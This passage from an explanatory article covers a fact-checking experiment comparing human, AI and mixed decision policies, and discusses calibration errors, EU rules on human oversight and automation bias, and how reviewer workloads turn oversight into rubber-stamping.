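Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters raised the possibility that less precise advice might keep people alert. In the fact-checking experiment, making the AI's predictions less precise would have done more harm than good. People who saw probabilities of 24% for one statement and 81% for another would be right about 76% of the time on average. If they saw the average, 52.5%, for both, they would be right only about 63% of the time. The best policy therefore showed people the AI's full prediction in every case they had to decide.

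In the second stage, new participants judged 40 statements each under five policies. The table shows four of the policies and adds full automation for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Policy | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
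| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the prediction | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the prediction | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |

Compared with showing people every prediction, the best policy prevented 2.6 errors per 100 statements and saved more than half of the human time. Most remedies improve one of these but worsen the other. Showing people the prediction in uncertain cases added very little, because uncertain predictions contain little information. Compared with full automation, the best policy produced 1.6 more correct answers per 100 statements, and each additional correct answer took about 21 minutes of human work.

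Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities in the same way. Working alone with web search, the model was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still give people about 14% of the statements but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Having people decide everything with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83%. The model may be more accurate than these figures indicate, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

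### Errors in the confident cases

Under the best policy, nobody will catch the AI's mistakes in the cases it decides. The published figures imply that GPT-4o would get roughly 15% of those cases wrong, or about 8 of every 100 statements overall. People would have made more mistakes on the same cases, though not always the same ones.

The cut-offs of 33% and 69% also treat every mistake as equally serious and ignore the value of human time, so a shop would need different ones. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that a customer's return period has passed, and a wrong refusal costs the customer and the shop a combined $150. Refusing automatically has an expected cost of $7.50, while a 60-second check costs 60 cents and would usually catch the mistake. A human agent should therefore check this case even though the AI is confident. The method allows for other goals, but each employer would have to measure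 how its own workers perform and decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

The policy also depends on the AI's confidence being accurate. An AI that has never seen the 30-day promotion may be 99% sure that the limit is 14 days. Its probabilities could be accurate across all orders but badly wrong for promotional ones, and the policy would then refuse the customer's return without any agent seeing it. A company can correct the probabilities if it knows the right answers. Once agents stop looking at confident cases, the company would need to have them check a random sample of those cases to find out when the AI is wrong.

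### The legal duty of human oversight

Employers can't always legally leave decisions to AI, because the EU's data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Among the policies that left the decision to a person, the best in the fact-checking experiment was to show the AI's prediction every time. Showing only three levels of probability, like a traffic light, worked just as well.

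Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, described as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output, especially with systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. The high-risk category includes many uses in hiring and credit scoring, but would not usually include an ordinary tool for drafting replies about returns.

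Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because people in the warning experiments who knew that the AI made mistakes still followed many of them. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or specify how to ensure that human intervention is meaningful. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include time, but the Act sets no minimum review time or maximum number of cases per reviewer.

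Suppose a reviewer has to approve 480 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, or one a minute, and a proper review takes five minutes. The reviewer can examine 96 cases properly and must approve the other 384 unread. If 5% of the decisions are wrong and a proper review catches 80% of errors, the reviewer will catch about 4 of the 24 mistakes. The other 20 will go out with a person's approval, which may make them look more trustworthy than if the AI had openly decided alone. Reviewing every case properly would take another 32 hours of work a day.

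Choosing the cases better would help. If the AI's confidence or a second system could be used to pick 96 cases that contained half of the mistakes, the same reviewer would catch about 10 instead of 4. To find out whether oversight works, a regulator could require employers to plant errors among the decisions and report how many of them reviewers catch at their normal workload.
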